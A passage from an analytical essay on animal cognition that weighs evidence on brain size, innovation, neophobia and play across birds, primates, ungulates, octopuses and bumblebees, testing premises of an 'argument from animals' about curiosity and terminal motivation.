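Whether researchers use absolute or relative brain size can decide the result. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 36 species, from elephants to zebra finches. According to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026), absolute brain size predicted performance, but relative brain size was not a strong predictor. Deaner and colleagues had also found in 2007 that absolute size better predicted how primates performed in the laboratory. Reader and colleagues compared their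 general factor with four measures of the neocortex, the folded outer part of the mammalian brain. The table shows how much variation each measure shares with the factor.

| Brain measure | Across species | With phylogenetic control |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex ÷ rest of brain | 35% | 27% |
| Neocortex and striatum ÷ brainstem | 55% | 25% |
| Neocortex volume (logarithm) | 55% | 19% |
| Neocortex relative to what the rest of the brain predicts | 1% | 3% |

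The last measure showed no relationship. Reader and colleagues consider it a poor measure because other parts of the brain may have grown along with the neocortex. But the first three relationships also weakened when they took body weight into account, so part of the pattern is that larger primates score higher.

MacLean's study also measured only one ability, so it could not show that the ability belongs to a general factor. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, found that different tests of self-control often give conflicting results. They also cited studies published after MacLean's in which animals with smaller brains did about as well as those with larger ones.

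Neuron counts may explain some of these surprises. Songbirds and parrots pack their neurons much more densely than most mammals, so the weights of a crow's brain and a monkey's brain aren't directly comparable. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens have skills similar to those of apes, whose brains are more than twenty times as heavy. Comparing neuron counts would be fairer than comparing brain sizes, but biologists have counts for far fewer species. Barton and Barrett also object to reducing a brain to its neuron count, since much depends on which neurons they are and what they connect.

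None of these measures shows what selection favored. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so large brains must usually have brought some benefit, but it need not have been general intelligence. Basava and colleagues compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Brains were larger in species that live in shallow water or on the seafloor, and brain size had no clear relationship with social life. This fits the idea that large brains help animals learn to find food in complicated surroundings, though the researchers do not claim to have shown that the surroundings caused the differences in brain size.

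### How researchers count innovations

*Animal and human innovation* (Reader, Morand-Ferron and Flynn, 2016) counts a new behavior as an innovation only if the animal learned it, which excludes accidents. Counting only a behavior's first appearance in a population prevents a species from scoring higher just because its members copy each other.

To count innovations in birds, researchers search journals for feeding behavior that observers described with phrases such as "never observed" or "first report". They distinguish new foods from technical innovations, which are new ways of finding or handling food. Wang and Liu (2021), in *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, used a database that other researchers had built from 204 ornithology journals. Of the 8,645 species they considered, 7,397 had no recorded innovation.

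A blank record may mean only that nobody was watching. Researchers correct for this by comparing each species with others that biologists have studied about as much. Suppose that the typical number of innovations is 0.4 times the square root of the number of articles about a species. (These numbers are invented, and in practice researchers estimate the relationship from the data.)

| Species | Articles | Innovations recorded | Innovations expected | Recorded ÷ expected | Corrected score |
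|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 9 | 12 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| B | 400 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| C | 100 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.30 |
| D | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.30 |

The corrected score is the logarithm of the ratio, so a species that innovates exactly as much as expected scores zero. Species A has more recorded innovations than C but a lower score, because ornithologists have written nine times as many articles about it. Scores for little-studied birds are unreliable. For example, a single extra report would raise species D from the lowest score in the table to zero.

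This correction cannot remove every bias. An ornithologist who expects crows to be clever may report odd behavior that they would have ignored in a pigeon. Reader and colleagues, in their review of innovation, suspect that the reports capture only the most striking cases. The counts also measure variety, as they point out, so a species that relies on one ingenious technique every day gets only one point for it.

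### From bird orders to carnivores

Louis Lefebvre and colleagues published the first large comparison of this kind in 1997. It covered 17 orders of birds in North America and the British Isles, according to *Behavioral flexibility* (Lea, Chow and colleagues, 2020). Orders with large forebrains for their body size had more innovations, and a second study found the same in Australasia. But orders are very broad categories. The one that includes crows contains about half of all bird species, so comparing 17 orders reveals little about how any two species differ.

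In 2002 Simon Reader and Kevin Laland extended the method to primates and found that species with a larger neocortex innovated more. They also counted tool use and learning from others, and all three measures rose together. But the records were very uneven. Lefebvre notes that three groups (chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins) supplied 96% of the recorded cases of tool use. The pattern could therefore depend heavily on a few well-known animals, so it matters that the 2011 factor still appeared when the great apes were excluded.

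In 2016, Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues tested whether captive carnivores from 39 species could get past an obstacle to reach food. Species with larger brains for their body size were more successful. Testing the animals directly avoids the bias in what observers choose to report, and the result adds a third group of animals in which the pattern appears. But solving a puzzle in a zoo may not require the same abilities as inventing something in the wild.

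### Fifteen species of perching birds

Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024), in *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, examined whether species that show more technical innovation in the wild are also better at solving problems. They tested 203 perching birds from 15 species, including blue jays, starlings and sparrows. They caught 178 in New York State and added 12 zebra finches and 13 canaries from captivity.

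Each bird faced four kinds of task. The first was problem-solving, with four puzzles that had food inside. The bird had to pull a cork from a flask, flip a lid off a container, tear through aluminum foil, or drag a container out by a stick. It had up to ten five-minute attempts at each puzzle and no training in how to solve it. The foil puzzle was the easiest, and 139 birds solved it. The stick puzzle was the hardest, and 80 did.

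To test self-control, the researchers taught the birds to take food from the open end of an opaque tube and then replaced it with a transparent one. A bird passed if it went around to the end without first pecking at the food through the wall. In the associative learning task, a bird had to learn which of two colors marked the container with food. The next day, to test reversal learning, the researchers switched the colors so that the bird had to learn the opposite rule. They also measured neophobia, by timing how long a bird took to feed beside a strange object such as an inflated purple glove, and shyness, by timing how long it took to feed after a person had disturbed it.

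Species that needed fewer attempts at the puzzles had more technical innovations in the wild, after correction for research effort. They also had larger brains, in both absolute and relative terms. These relationships held after the researchers accounted for shared ancestry, breadth of diet, body condition, the type of food reward and the hours without food. Problem-solving had no clear relationship with eating new foods.

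The other three tasks had no clear relationship with brain size, either kind of innovation, or problem-solving. Species that were quick at associative learning were also quick at reversal learning, but that was the only link between different kinds of task. A species' average neophobia or shyness did not predict how it did on any of the tasks. Among individual birds, however, shyer ones were worse at the puzzles but better at reversal learning and self-control.

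These results support the claim that larger-brained birds innovate more, and make it less likely that field reports only reflect what ornithologists expect to see. They are less favorable to the claim about *general* intelligence. If a large brain made a bird better at every kind of problem, the larger-brained species should also have learned faster and shown more self-control. Puzzle-solving skill was somewhat general, since the four puzzles required different movements and species good at one tended to be good at the others. But every puzzle involved removing an obstacle to get food.

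Persistence may be one reason for the split. A bird that keeps trying is more likely to get a stuck lid off, but it may also be slower to give up on a color that is no longer rewarded. Persistence could therefore improve performance on one task and worsen it on the other, even if a general ability contributed to both. Fifteen species are also too few to rule out weaker links. The estimated relationship between reversal learning and absolute brain size was in the same direction as the one for problem-solving and about half as large, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

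### Introduced birds and crows

Two other studies found no relationship between brain size and innovation. Wang and Liu examined 144 bird species introduced outside their native ranges. The correlation was −0.046 for all innovations, −0.085 for new foods and −0.005 for new techniques. If the species were independent of each other, a correlation of −0.046 in a sample this size would make a true correlation above about 0.12 unlikely.

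This result deserves some weight, but an obvious weakness is that Wang and Liu used the total number of innovations recorded for each species, apparently without correcting for research effort. In the example above, this method would rank species A above species C. Wang and Liu also did not control for phylogeny in their correlations. Finally, people do not choose which birds to transport at random, so introduced birds may not be typical of birds in general.

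In a larger set of 247 introduced species, however, those with higher innovation counts were more likely to establish a population. Counts of new techniques predicted this better than counts of new foods. Innovation may help birds survive in unfamiliar places, but species that have settled in several countries may also attract more ornithologists, who then report more innovations.

*Brains, tools, innovation and biogeography in crows and ravens* tested the relationship within the crow genus, this time controlling for phylogeny. Observers had recorded innovations in 17 of its 40 species and tool use in 10. Species with these records did not have larger brains for their body size than the rest. But the comparison treated a species with one recorded innovation the same as a species with several. Brain size also follows body size closely within the genus, which left little variation to explain.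 The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the common ancestor of all crows already had a large brain, and that its descendants innovate when circumstances require it.

If so, brain size may help explain why crows innovate more than most other birds without explaining why one crow innovates more than another. In their review, Reader and colleagues describe a study of wild great tits that found very little genetic variation in problem-solving. The birds differed partly because of the conditions in which they grew up. Selection can only change a trait that offspring inherit, so this finding raises the question of how problem-solving evolved. But the study covered a single population, and past selection may have removed most of its genetic variation in problem-solving.

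### What innovation shows about motivation

The number of innovations recorded for a species depends on the animals' abilities, their opportunities and what they wanted. New techniques seem to be a better sign of ability than new foods, since only new techniques predicted problem-solving in the perching birds. Audet and colleagues suggest that new foods may instead come from being an opportunistic eater. A species that already eats many things and often encounters unfamiliar foods will have more chances to try one. In primates, though, Reader and colleagues found no significant correlation between innovation and the number of food types in a species' diet, so innovation is not just a by-product of eating widely.

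Neither kind of innovation requires an animal to want anything beyond food. The puzzle experiment deliberately tested hungry birds. Under the researchers' formula, a 20-gram bird would go about 15 hours without food before testing when the night was 12 hours long. Pulling a cork for a mealworm after such a fast is very good evidence that the bird wants to eat. It is no evidence that the bird enjoys pulling corks, because a single-goal maximizer that wanted only food would do the same.

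But hunger only partly explains innovation in the wild. Reader and colleagues compare three ideas about what prompts it: need, opportunity and free time. One study found that capuchins, orangutans and chimpanzees did not use tools more when their preferred foods were scarce, but did when they often came across foods that tools could help them get. If the same is true of inventing tools, two equally intelligent species could have very different records of innovation because only one lives where nuts are common. Rooks can use tools, and do so in captivity, but apparently not in the wild.

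Motivation may also affect innovation. Reader and colleagues point out that selection could increase innovation without improving animals' reasoning, by making them more attracted to new things or more willing to persist without a reward. The relationship between brain size and innovation might then partly reflect differences in what animals want. Comparisons between species cannot show which came first. This is one reason other researchers have bred guppies for larger brains.

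Free time is the idea most relevant to terminal motivations. Captive orangutans innovate more than wild ones, even though they are fed and have no predators. The proposed explanation is that safety lets them explore for long periods without interruption. This would explain why they can explore for so long, but they must also have some motivation to explore. That motivation could still be food, since captive apes often get food from puzzles and visitors, or it could be an interest in unfamiliar things for their own sake.

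## Attraction to novelty and fear of it

Premise 2 of the argument from animals includes the claim that the more intelligent lineages seek novelty more than other animals do. But most of the large comparisons between species have measured neophobia, the avoidance of new objects, foods or places, rather than neophilia, the attraction to them. An animal can have a lot of both or very little of either, so they are not opposite ends of one scale.

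### Measuring attraction and avoidance separately

A wild orangutan may climb toward a strange object while scratching itself and squeaking in agitation. Schuppli, Nellissen and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans’ curiosity*, measured these reactions separately. They hung a honey-filled log in the canopy of a Sumatran forest and watched 23 orangutans over 170 trials. They treated a quick or close approach as a sign of attraction to novelty (neophilia), scratching and agitated calls as signs of fear of it (neophobia), and looking at or touching the log as exploration, a third tendency.

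Young orangutans began to approach after 3.4 minutes on average, mothers after 8.6, and adult males after 19.9. The young were also more likely than the males to show agitation. This is some evidence that neophobia and neophilia are separate tendencies, because if neophobia were just a lack of neophilia, the young should have been the calmest. However, the young may have been agitated because they went closer, and orangutans also scratch for other reasons. In addition, an animal that hurries toward the log may want the honey and have no interest in the novelty.

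Neophobia may not be a single trait either. *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia* reports that house sparrows' wariness of new places does not predict their wariness of new objects. The largest comparisons between species have tested only reactions to new objects.

In the standard test, researchers put an animal's usual food beside an object it has never seen. They time how long the animal takes to touch the food, repeat the test without the object, and subtract the second time from the first. The table shows this difference score for three imaginary birds.

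| Bird | Seconds to touch food beside the object | Seconds without the object | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| B | 420 | 300 | 120 |
| C | 35 | 40 | −5 |

Bird B took longer to feed beside the object, but it was also slow to feed without it, perhaps because it wasn't hungry. The object delayed bird A three times as long as it delayed bird B, so A is more neophobic.

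Bird C's score shows only that the object did not delay its eating. C may have liked the object or ignored it. A bird that stopped to examine the object before eating would get a high score and so look fearful. A low difference score is therefore evidence of low neophobia, but not of neophilia. A better test of neophilia would present a new object with no food nearby, so that the animal has less reason to approach unless the object attracts it.

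### What predicts neophobia in 136 species of birds

The largest study to use difference scores is *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* (Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues, 2025). The ManyBirds Project, a collaboration of laboratories, zoos and field sites, tested 1,439 birds of 136 species from 25 orders. The novel objects were blue, yellow, green and red, partly shiny, and between a third and a half of the bird's size. None had parts that looked like eyes, which might have suggested a predator.

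The researchers retested many of the birds about two weeks later to see whether their reactions were consistent. The time birds took to feed beside the object had a repeatability of 0.52, meaning that about half of the variation came from lasting differences in wariness between individuals.

The study tested three ideas about why species differ:

- The *neophobia threshold hypothesis* holds that wariness keeps a species specialized, because a bird that avoids unfamiliar things seldom discovers new foods. Specialists should then be more neophobic than generalists.
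- The *dangerous niche hypothesis* holds that neophobia protects animals where unfamiliar things are likely to be harmful. Migrants should be more neophobic, because they pass through many places without time to learn what is safe.
- *Life history theory* predicts that animals that live long and breed slowly will take fewer risks. Large birds tend to live this way, so they should be more neophobic. (The dangerous niche hypothesis predicts the reverse, since large birds have fewer predators.)

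Diet and migration were both associated with the difference score after controlling for how closely the species were related. The researchers scored each species' diet from one to seven by the number of food categories it includes. The difference score fell by about 62 seconds with each additional category, so a species that eats from five categories would hesitate about four minutes less than an otherwise similar species that eats from one. Nonmigratory species scored about 136 seconds lower than migratory ones.

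The sizes of both effects are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 13 to 109 seconds for diet and 6 to 275 seconds for migration. Only three species had diets of six or seven categories, and two of those were highly neophobic, so the diet effect comes from the other 133 species. An earlier comparison of close relatives, *Migratory New World Blackbirds (Icterids) Are More Neophobic*, supports the migration result.

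The difference scores showed no clear effect of body mass, territoriality, domestication, use of land that people have altered, or the number and complexity of a species' habitats. Habitat and domestication did have effects when the researchers analyzed the times with and without the object separately. Birds tested in groups were warier than birds tested alone, perhaps because each waited for another to take the risk.

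Because the researchers had chosen to study ecology, they did not include brain size as a predictor, so the results cannot show whether more intelligent birds are less neophobic. The most and least neophobic birds do not suggest an obvious link. According to the University of Exeter's *Major new study discovers diet and migratory behaviour shape neophobia*, grebes and flamingos were the most neophobic, while falcons and pheasants were among the least. Pheasants are not known for their intelligence. Average neophobia also did not predict problem-solving in the 15 species of perching birds that Audet and colleagues tested.

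### Parrots, crows and other wary innovators

If intelligence brings love of novelty, parrots and crows should show it. Claudia Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues compared 61 parrot species in 2002. According to a summary by Miller and colleagues, parrots that eat many insects were more neophobic, and parrots that eat more leaves were less so. One possible reason is that some insects sting or are poisonous, though many leaves are poisonous too. The study examined ecology, so it doesn't show whether the more intelligent parrots were bolder.

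An earlier study of ten species of corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays, linked neophobia to urban habitat use, flock size, food storing and social life. Species that live in family groups were less neophobic than those that live in territorial pairs. The study could not test the effect of diet breadth because the ten species have similar diets. It also found four correlates in only ten species, so some may not hold up in a larger sample. The ManyBirds analysis could not check them in the same birds because it excluded the corvid data, whose trials were too short.

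Ravens are a hard case for the claim because they do about as well as great apes on many tests of intelligence, yet are often wary of new things. Miller and colleagues, in their 2026 review of corvid development, report that neophobia rises between the juvenile and sub-adult stages in both ravens and carrion crows. In a separate experiment, birds of these two species took longer to touch a new item when a companion was present, but then handled it more often, which a difference score would have missed.

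Other corvids are wary too. *Street smart* describes an experiment with 12 kinds of birds that live in towns, using natural objects, litter, and artificial objects unlike anything the birds knew. The corvids were highly neophobic but approached litter faster in towns than in the countryside. Town birds have probably learned that litter often contains food. If so, their boldness towards litter comes from experience and need not involve a liking for novelty.

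Great apes also don't fit the pattern in birds, where species with varied diets tend to have low neophobia. Wild apes have varied diets, but their neophobia is high. Forss (2019), in *Differences in novel food response between Pongo*, notes that they need to be cautious about new things.

Some of the most innovative species are also among the most afraid of novelty, which biologists call the innovation paradox. One proposed solution is that these animals learn from others what is safe and then explore it thoroughly. For example, a young ape that watches its mother handle a fruit does not have to take the first risk. If so, a strong fear of novelty and a strong tendency to explore can evolve together in long-lived animals, which have much to lose from a single mistake.

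So the hard cases count against the idea that intelligence makes animals less afraid of novelty, but they do not rule out that intelligent animals explore more once they feel safe. Some evidence from primates suggests that they do. *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects* (Laumer, Kansal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tendency to explore objects with hands and mouths is weakest in lemurs and their close relatives, stronger in the monkeys of the Americas, stronger still in those of Africa and Asia, and strongest in great apes. But this compares only a few large branches of the primate family tree, and apes may handle objects more partly because their hands are better suited to it.

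### Neophobia and problem-solving in hoofed mammals

Neophobia can also make an animal seem less intelligent than it is, because an animal that won't approach a puzzle can't solve it. Caicoya, Schaffer and colleagues (2023), in *Innovation across 13 ungulate species*, studied this in 111 zoo animals, including giraffes, goats, camels and gazelles. They first offered each animal familiar food in two places, one of them near a new object. An animal's neophobia score was the share of its time in the feeding area spent on the side without the object. They then gave each group food in covered plastic cups, which the animals could open with their muzzles.

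About 62% of the animals approached the cups at least once, and 36% got food out. Animals that were less afraid of new things were more likely to do both. Animals that kept more to themselves were also more likely to get the food. Species with broader diets did no better. The researchers could not test brain size, because nobody had published measurements for all 13 species.

The link between low neophobia and success may have little to do with intelligence. The cups were new objects themselves, so animals that had avoided one new object could be expected to avoid them too. The analysis counted animals that never came near the cups as failures. Eight animals had the highest possible neophobia score because they had stayed away from the food altogether once the object appeared, so they would probably not try the cups. Caicoya and colleagues add that the task was easy enough for an animal to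 solve by pushing at the lids without understanding them.

Boldness alone could therefore raise a species' scores for both innovation and novelty-seeking. But it cannot explain every case, since ravens are both wary and innovative.

### The captivity effect

Wild apes often avoid objects that captive apes investigate eagerly. For *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans*, Forss, Schuppli and colleagues (2015) put new objects on platforms in the forest canopy and filmed them with motion-triggered cameras. Over many encounters in several months, wild orangutans in both Borneo and Sumatra gradually came closer but avoided touching the objects. Orangutans in two zoos were immediately attracted to the same objects.

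This difference between wild and captive members of a species is called the captivity effect, and it extends to innovation. *An evaluation of the geographic method for recognizing innovations in nature* describes experiments in which zoo orangutans produced up to 13 innovations beyond the ones from the wild that the researchers were trying to confirm.

Reduced fear of new objects explains only part of the effect, because zoo orangutans also explore familiar objects more than wild orangutans do. Laumer and colleagues recorded about 12,000 episodes in which wild and zoo orangutans handled things to investigate them. The zoo animals did this more often and used 123 different actions as a group, compared with 63 in the wild. They used more actions even on natural objects found in both places. But a typical episode lasted about 30 seconds in either setting, so wild orangutans were just as persistent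 once they had started. Some of the difference may arise because orangutans high in trees need their hands to hold on.

Captive animals have more spare time and energy than wild ones, fewer dangers, and more experience of people and their belongings, any of which could make them more curious. Forss, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2021), in *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys*, tried to separate these causes. They gave eight kinds of new items, including toy cars, seashells and popcorn, to two captive groups, four wild groups that were used to researchers, and one wild group that fled from people. Relative to group size, the captive monkeys approached the items most often and the monkeys that fled from people did so least often.

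The wild groups lived in the same reserve, with similar predators and food, so differences in free time or danger probably don't explain why the groups that knew researchers were bolder. Forss and colleagues conclude that familiarity with people was the main cause. This is plausible, but only one group was unfamiliar with people, and it may have been unusually timid for some other reason. The familiar groups had also received food in earlier experiments, so they may have approached hoping for more.

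The researchers reply that familiarity with people predicted how much the monkeys explored the items but not how often they approached. They argue that this would be odd if the monkeys had come only for food. But the researchers measured familiarity by the share of a group that walked up to an unfamiliar man carrying food. Boldness or an expectation of food could also raise that share, so the measure doesn't isolate familiarity.

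Captivity affects species differently. Captive hyenas are less neophobic than wild ones and do better on some problems, but wild Mexican jays solved a problem faster than captive jays. Wild-caught and laboratory-raised Goffin's cockatoos differed mainly in whether they would take part, and were about equally innovative when they did. This makes it harder to compare species. About 90% of the birds in the ManyBirds study were captive, and if captivity reduces neophobia more in some species than in others, the species could rank differently in the wild.

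### Is curiosity fixed, or a response to safety?

Orangutans seem to have a built-in tendency to explore. Laumer and colleagues found that they first perform particular exploratory actions at about the same ages in zoos and in the wild. But how much they explore depends heavily on their circumstances. In the wild, exploration falls almost to zero at around eight, when young orangutans stop suckling and have to find all their own food. Zoo orangutans of that age, whose keepers feed them, still explore a great deal.

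The Sumatran experiment with the honey-filled log gives a more mixed picture of the effect of food. When more trees were bearing fruit, orangutans looked at the log for longer but took longer to approach it. Schuppli and colleagues suggest that plentiful food gives an animal time to gather information, while scarcity makes it readier to approach. The honey offers a simpler explanation of the approaches, since hungrier animals would be in more of a hurry to reach it. Longer looking by well-fed animals is better evidence of curiosity, because looking did not bring them any honey. (Even the leanest months in this forest were rich by orangutan standards, so the experiment could not show what real scarcity does.)

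A motivation can be terminal even if it appears only when an animal is safe. A frightened animal may stop eating, but that does not mean it eats for some further purpose. Captivity might therefore reveal curiosity that danger suppresses in the wild. It might also create some of that curiosity, because keepers encourage apes to handle things. The wild orangutans' long looks at the log are some evidence of curiosity that keepers did not create, but the honey makes the looks hard to interpret.

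Zoo orangutans are far more curious in their behavior than wild ones, although they belong to the same species and natural selection did not make them more intelligent. This is the most awkward fact for the argument from animals. A difference in curiosity between two species may likewise reflect how safe each feels. *The reluctant innovator*, a paper on creativity in orangutans, proposes that our ancestors may have become more curious once predators no longer threatened them much. That is speculative, because it assumes that what holds for orangutans also held for early humans. But if it is right, greater safety could have made our ancestors more curious without their becoming any more intelligent.

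## Play

Animals play mostly when they are fed and safe, much as orangutans explore most in zoos. Premise 2 of the argument from animals includes the claim that more intelligent lineages play more. To test that claim, biologists need a way to recognize play in animals as different as dogs and turtles.

### What counts as play

Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, counts a behavior as play only if it meets five criteria:

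1. It is not fully useful in the form or setting in which it occurs.
2. It is voluntary, spontaneous, pleasurable, rewarding or done for its own sake. (Any one of these is enough.)
3. It differs from the serious version of the behavior, for example by being exaggerated, awkward or incomplete.
4. The animal repeats it, but not in a rigidly fixed form.
5. It begins when the animal is healthy, fed and free from serious stress.

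Play fighting between young rats is a clear example of play. Each rat tries to nuzzle the nape of the other's neck, which brings it no obvious benefit, whereas in a serious fight it would bite the rump or flanks. Males also nuzzle the nape in courtship, but females respond differently from young rats at play. *Evolving a Playful Brain* (Pellis and Iwaniuk, 2004) reports that young rats roll onto their backs in about 60% of their defenses, compared with about 7% for adult females courted by males, excluding cases where the male was trying to mount. Playing rats also take turns attacking, and vary their tactics with age and partner. *Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues, 2022) reports that hunger and the smell of a predator reduce play in rodents, and that rats come to prefer a place where they have had social play.

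The octopuses that repeatedly released and caught the cap of a test tube are a more doubtful example of play. They had just eaten and had no evident need to do this. But the tube had held a shrimp, so they may have been checking the cap for more food, in which case the behavior would fail the first criterion. The evidence for play would be stronger if they kept doing it for days with a cap that had never been near food.

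Meeting all five criteria does not prove that an animal has a terminal motivation to play. A behavior can meet the second criterion by being voluntary, and animals do many things voluntarily as a means to something else.

### Social, object and locomotor play

Biologists usually distinguish three kinds of play. Social play includes chasing and wrestling, object play includes carrying and biting things, and locomotor play includes running, leaping and twisting for no evident reason. These kinds can overlap, as when two dogs chase a stick and then fight over it.

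These kinds of play may have different motivations. Pellis and Iwaniuk describe captive otters that were fed at the same time each day. The otters played more with objects before the meal and more with each other after it. In marmosets, drugs that act on the brain's opioid system changed the amount of social play without affecting object or locomotor play. There is also some evidence for a single motivation. One young coyote failed to get its littermates to play and chased its own tail instead, but this anecdote is weaker evidence than the marmoset experiment.

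Combining different kinds of play into a single measure can mislead. Pellis and Iwaniuk rated more than twenty kinds of rodents from 1 to 3 on play fighting and on locomotor play. House mice scored 1 for play fighting and 3 for locomotor play, while marmots scored 3 and 1, so both would get a total of 4. Across the sample, rodents with more complex play fighting tended to have simpler locomotor play, even after controlling for phylogeny. If brain size were related to only one kind of play, or to the two in opposite ways, a total score could hide the relationship.

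The otters' play also shows why motivations are hard to count. Just before meals, the otters chewed objects as if eating prey, but did not swallow the pieces. Their object play may therefore come partly from the motivation to hunt and eat, rather than from a separate motivation.

### Why the link with brain size disappears within orders

*Do big-brained animals play more?* (Iwaniuk, Nelson and Pellis, 2001) is the best-known comparison of play and brain size in mammals. It covers 15 orders, which are large groups such as rodents and primates. Orders with larger brains had more playful species and more complex play. The researchers used a form of phylogenetic control, so shared ancestry is unlikely to explain the result. But when they compared species and families within orders, they found no significant relationship in rodents or primates, and inconsistent results in marsupials.

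The table shows how this can happen. The numbers are invented, and each order has three species.

| Order | Relative brain size of each species | Percentage of the day each spends playing | Average brain size | Average play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 3, 0, 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| B | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 6, 3, 6 | 1.2 | 5 |
| C | 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 | 7, 10, 7 | 1.6 | 8 |

The orders' averages for brain size and play rise together perfectly, but within each order the correlation between the two is zero. If a larger brain were enough to make a species play more, we would expect the larger-brained species in each order to play more too. The table suggests that some other difference between the orders matters. For example, the young in order C might have parents who feed and protect them for longer, which could favor both a large brain and a lot of play.

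The real data are less conclusive. Brain size usually varies less within an order than between orders, and researchers have only rough scores for play, so they could easily miss a weak relationship. In *Brain system size and adult – Adult play in primates*, Pellis and Iwaniuk write that the primate comparison also used play between adults, although most play is by juveniles. They add that neocortex size did not predict play in marsupials or primates either.

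Pellis and Iwaniuk suggest that a larger brain may make play more flexible rather than more common. They identified five levels of control over play fighting in mice, rats and their relatives. Hopping mice have only the simplest, the ability to attack playfully, while rats have all five, including the ability to adjust their play to their partner. Additional levels of control might explain why play is more complex in larger-brained orders, but nobody had yet tested whether species with more levels have larger brains. The comparison between house mice and rats doesn't fit this explanation, because house mice have larger brains for their size but much simpler play fighting.

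So playful species seem to be concentrated in the larger-brained orders of mammals, which gives premise 2 some support. But the results within orders are evidence against a larger brain being enough to make a species evolve to be more playful, and premise 4 needs some kind of causal link.

### Playful birds

Birds show a similar pattern. In 2003, Judy Diamond and Alan Bond found that social play was more common in larger-brained orders of birds, but that brain size did not predict how complex that play was within groups of birds.

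*Play behaviour, not tool using, relates to brain mass* (Kaplan, 2020) reports a stronger relationship. The study covered 77 Australian bird species, of which 35 were known to play and 42 were not. The players had larger brains, and those that played socially had the largest. Tool users did not have larger brains than other birds.

However, the study did not control for shared ancestry. Its statistical tests treated each species as independent, although at least 18 of the 35 players were parrots. Kaplan did analyze parrots separately from other birds, and players had larger brains in both groups. The result is therefore less likely to be just a difference between parrots and other birds, but analyzing the groups separately does not correct for ancestry within each group, and ten of the playing parrots were cockatoos.

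Kaplan's measure of relative brain size is also a problem, because dividing the logarithm of brain weight by the logarithm of body weight does not remove the effect of body size. Suppose a 100-gram bird has a 1.6-gram brain and a 1,000-gram bird has a 6.3-gram brain, both typical for their size. The smaller bird scores 0.10 and the larger one 0.27. The actual averages were 0.10 for non-players and 0.28 for players.

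Kaplan reports that players and non-players had similar average body weights. But the non-players included many tiny birds, such as wrens and thornbills, and a few very heavy ones, such as the wedge-tailed eagle, which would raise the average. A typical non-player may therefore have been much smaller than a typical player. The published averages are also inconsistent, because non-players averaged 0.22 among parrots and 1.09 among other birds but 0.10 overall, and an overall average can't be lower than both group averages.

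Social players also lived longer, about 47 years on average, compared with 20 for other players and 17 for non-players. Long-lived birds often have a long youth under their parents' protection, which could give them time to grow a large brain and to play.

### Particular brain regions in primates

Whole-brain size may be the wrong measure if play depends on only part of the brain. Kerney, Smaers and colleagues (2017) studied a network that helps primates plan and carry out complex behavior in *The coevolution of play and the cortico-cerebellar system in primates*. The network links parts of the cortex, including the prefrontal cortex, with the rear of the cerebellum.

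For eight primate species, the researchers compared the relative size of these regions with the share of the day each species plays. The relative size of the prefrontal cortex shared 74% of its variation with play, and that of the rear of the cerebellum shared 84%. Two regions outside the network, one for basic vision and one for basic movement, shared less than 4%. This makes it less likely that playful primates simply have more of every kind of brain tissue.

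But with only eight species, the true figure for the prefrontal cortex could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 95%, assuming the species are independent of each other. The estimates of playing time also came from studies of both wild and captive animals, which could distort the ranking if captivity affects play as much as it affects exploration.

A second comparison used twelve species and a rating of how often adults play together. The prefrontal cortex was relatively larger in species where such play is common than in those where observers have not seen it, but the cerebellum showed no clear difference. Kerney and colleagues suggest this measure of play may have been too narrow.

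They favor the explanation that play helps primates develop complex skills, but they accept that a species' ecology or the length of its youth could have produced both the play and the brain differences. They also cite a 2014 study by Stephen Montgomery in which primate species that played more also innovated more, used more tools and deceived each other more often. That study is the most direct evidence linking play to intelligent behavior, but it covered only 11 species.

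### Octopuses and bumblebees

Rats do not need a cortex to be motivated to play, but it makes their play more flexible. Pellis and Iwaniuk describe experiments in which researchers removed the cortex of rats shortly after birth. The rats still started play fights, took turns and defended themselves against 80–90% of attacks, but they did not change their tactics as they grew up or adjust them to their partners.

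Octopuses are a better test of whether play can evolve without a vertebrate brain. *When do octopuses play?* (2006) describes an experiment in which 14 common octopuses received Lego objects and food on seven consecutive days. Nine of them showed play-like behavior with the Lego, mostly between the third and sixth days. They had generally explored the objects first, which suggests the later behavior was more than an initial inspection. Hungrier octopuses did not play significantly more or less, so they were probably not just looking for food. The researchers think octopus play evolved separately from vertebrate play.

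But Kuba, Gutnick and Burghardt (2014) note in *Learning from play in octopus* that octopuses and their relatives have brains as large for their bodies as those of many fish, or larger, although smaller than those of birds and mammals. The three researchers knew of only four papers on exploration and play in octopuses.

Bumblebees are a more demanding test because their brains are tiny. Galpayage Dona and colleagues gave 45 bees a clear path from their nest to food, with loose wooden balls on one side and fixed balls on the other. Over 18 days the bees rolled balls 910 times, and one bee did so 117 times. After rolling their first ball, bees entered the area with loose balls about 33 times on average, compared with 21 times for the area with fixed balls.

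The bees don't seem to have been looking for food, because they never bit the balls or extended their tongues toward them. In females, ball rolling peaked early in life and then declined, while foraging continued to increase. The bees probably weren't clearing the path either, since the balls were not in the way and the bees sometimes rolled them toward it. Males did not try to mate with the balls.

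To test whether rolling was rewarding, the researchers let 42 other bees walk through a blue chamber and a yellow one, only one of which contained balls. When the bees later chose between the two chambers, both now empty, they tended to favor the color they associated with the balls. They also generally preferred yellow, but the balls had an effect beyond that. Because the other chamber had been empty during training, the bees may have liked having objects around rather than rolling them. In the earlier experiment, however, bees preferred loose balls to fixed ones, which is some evidence that movement mattered.

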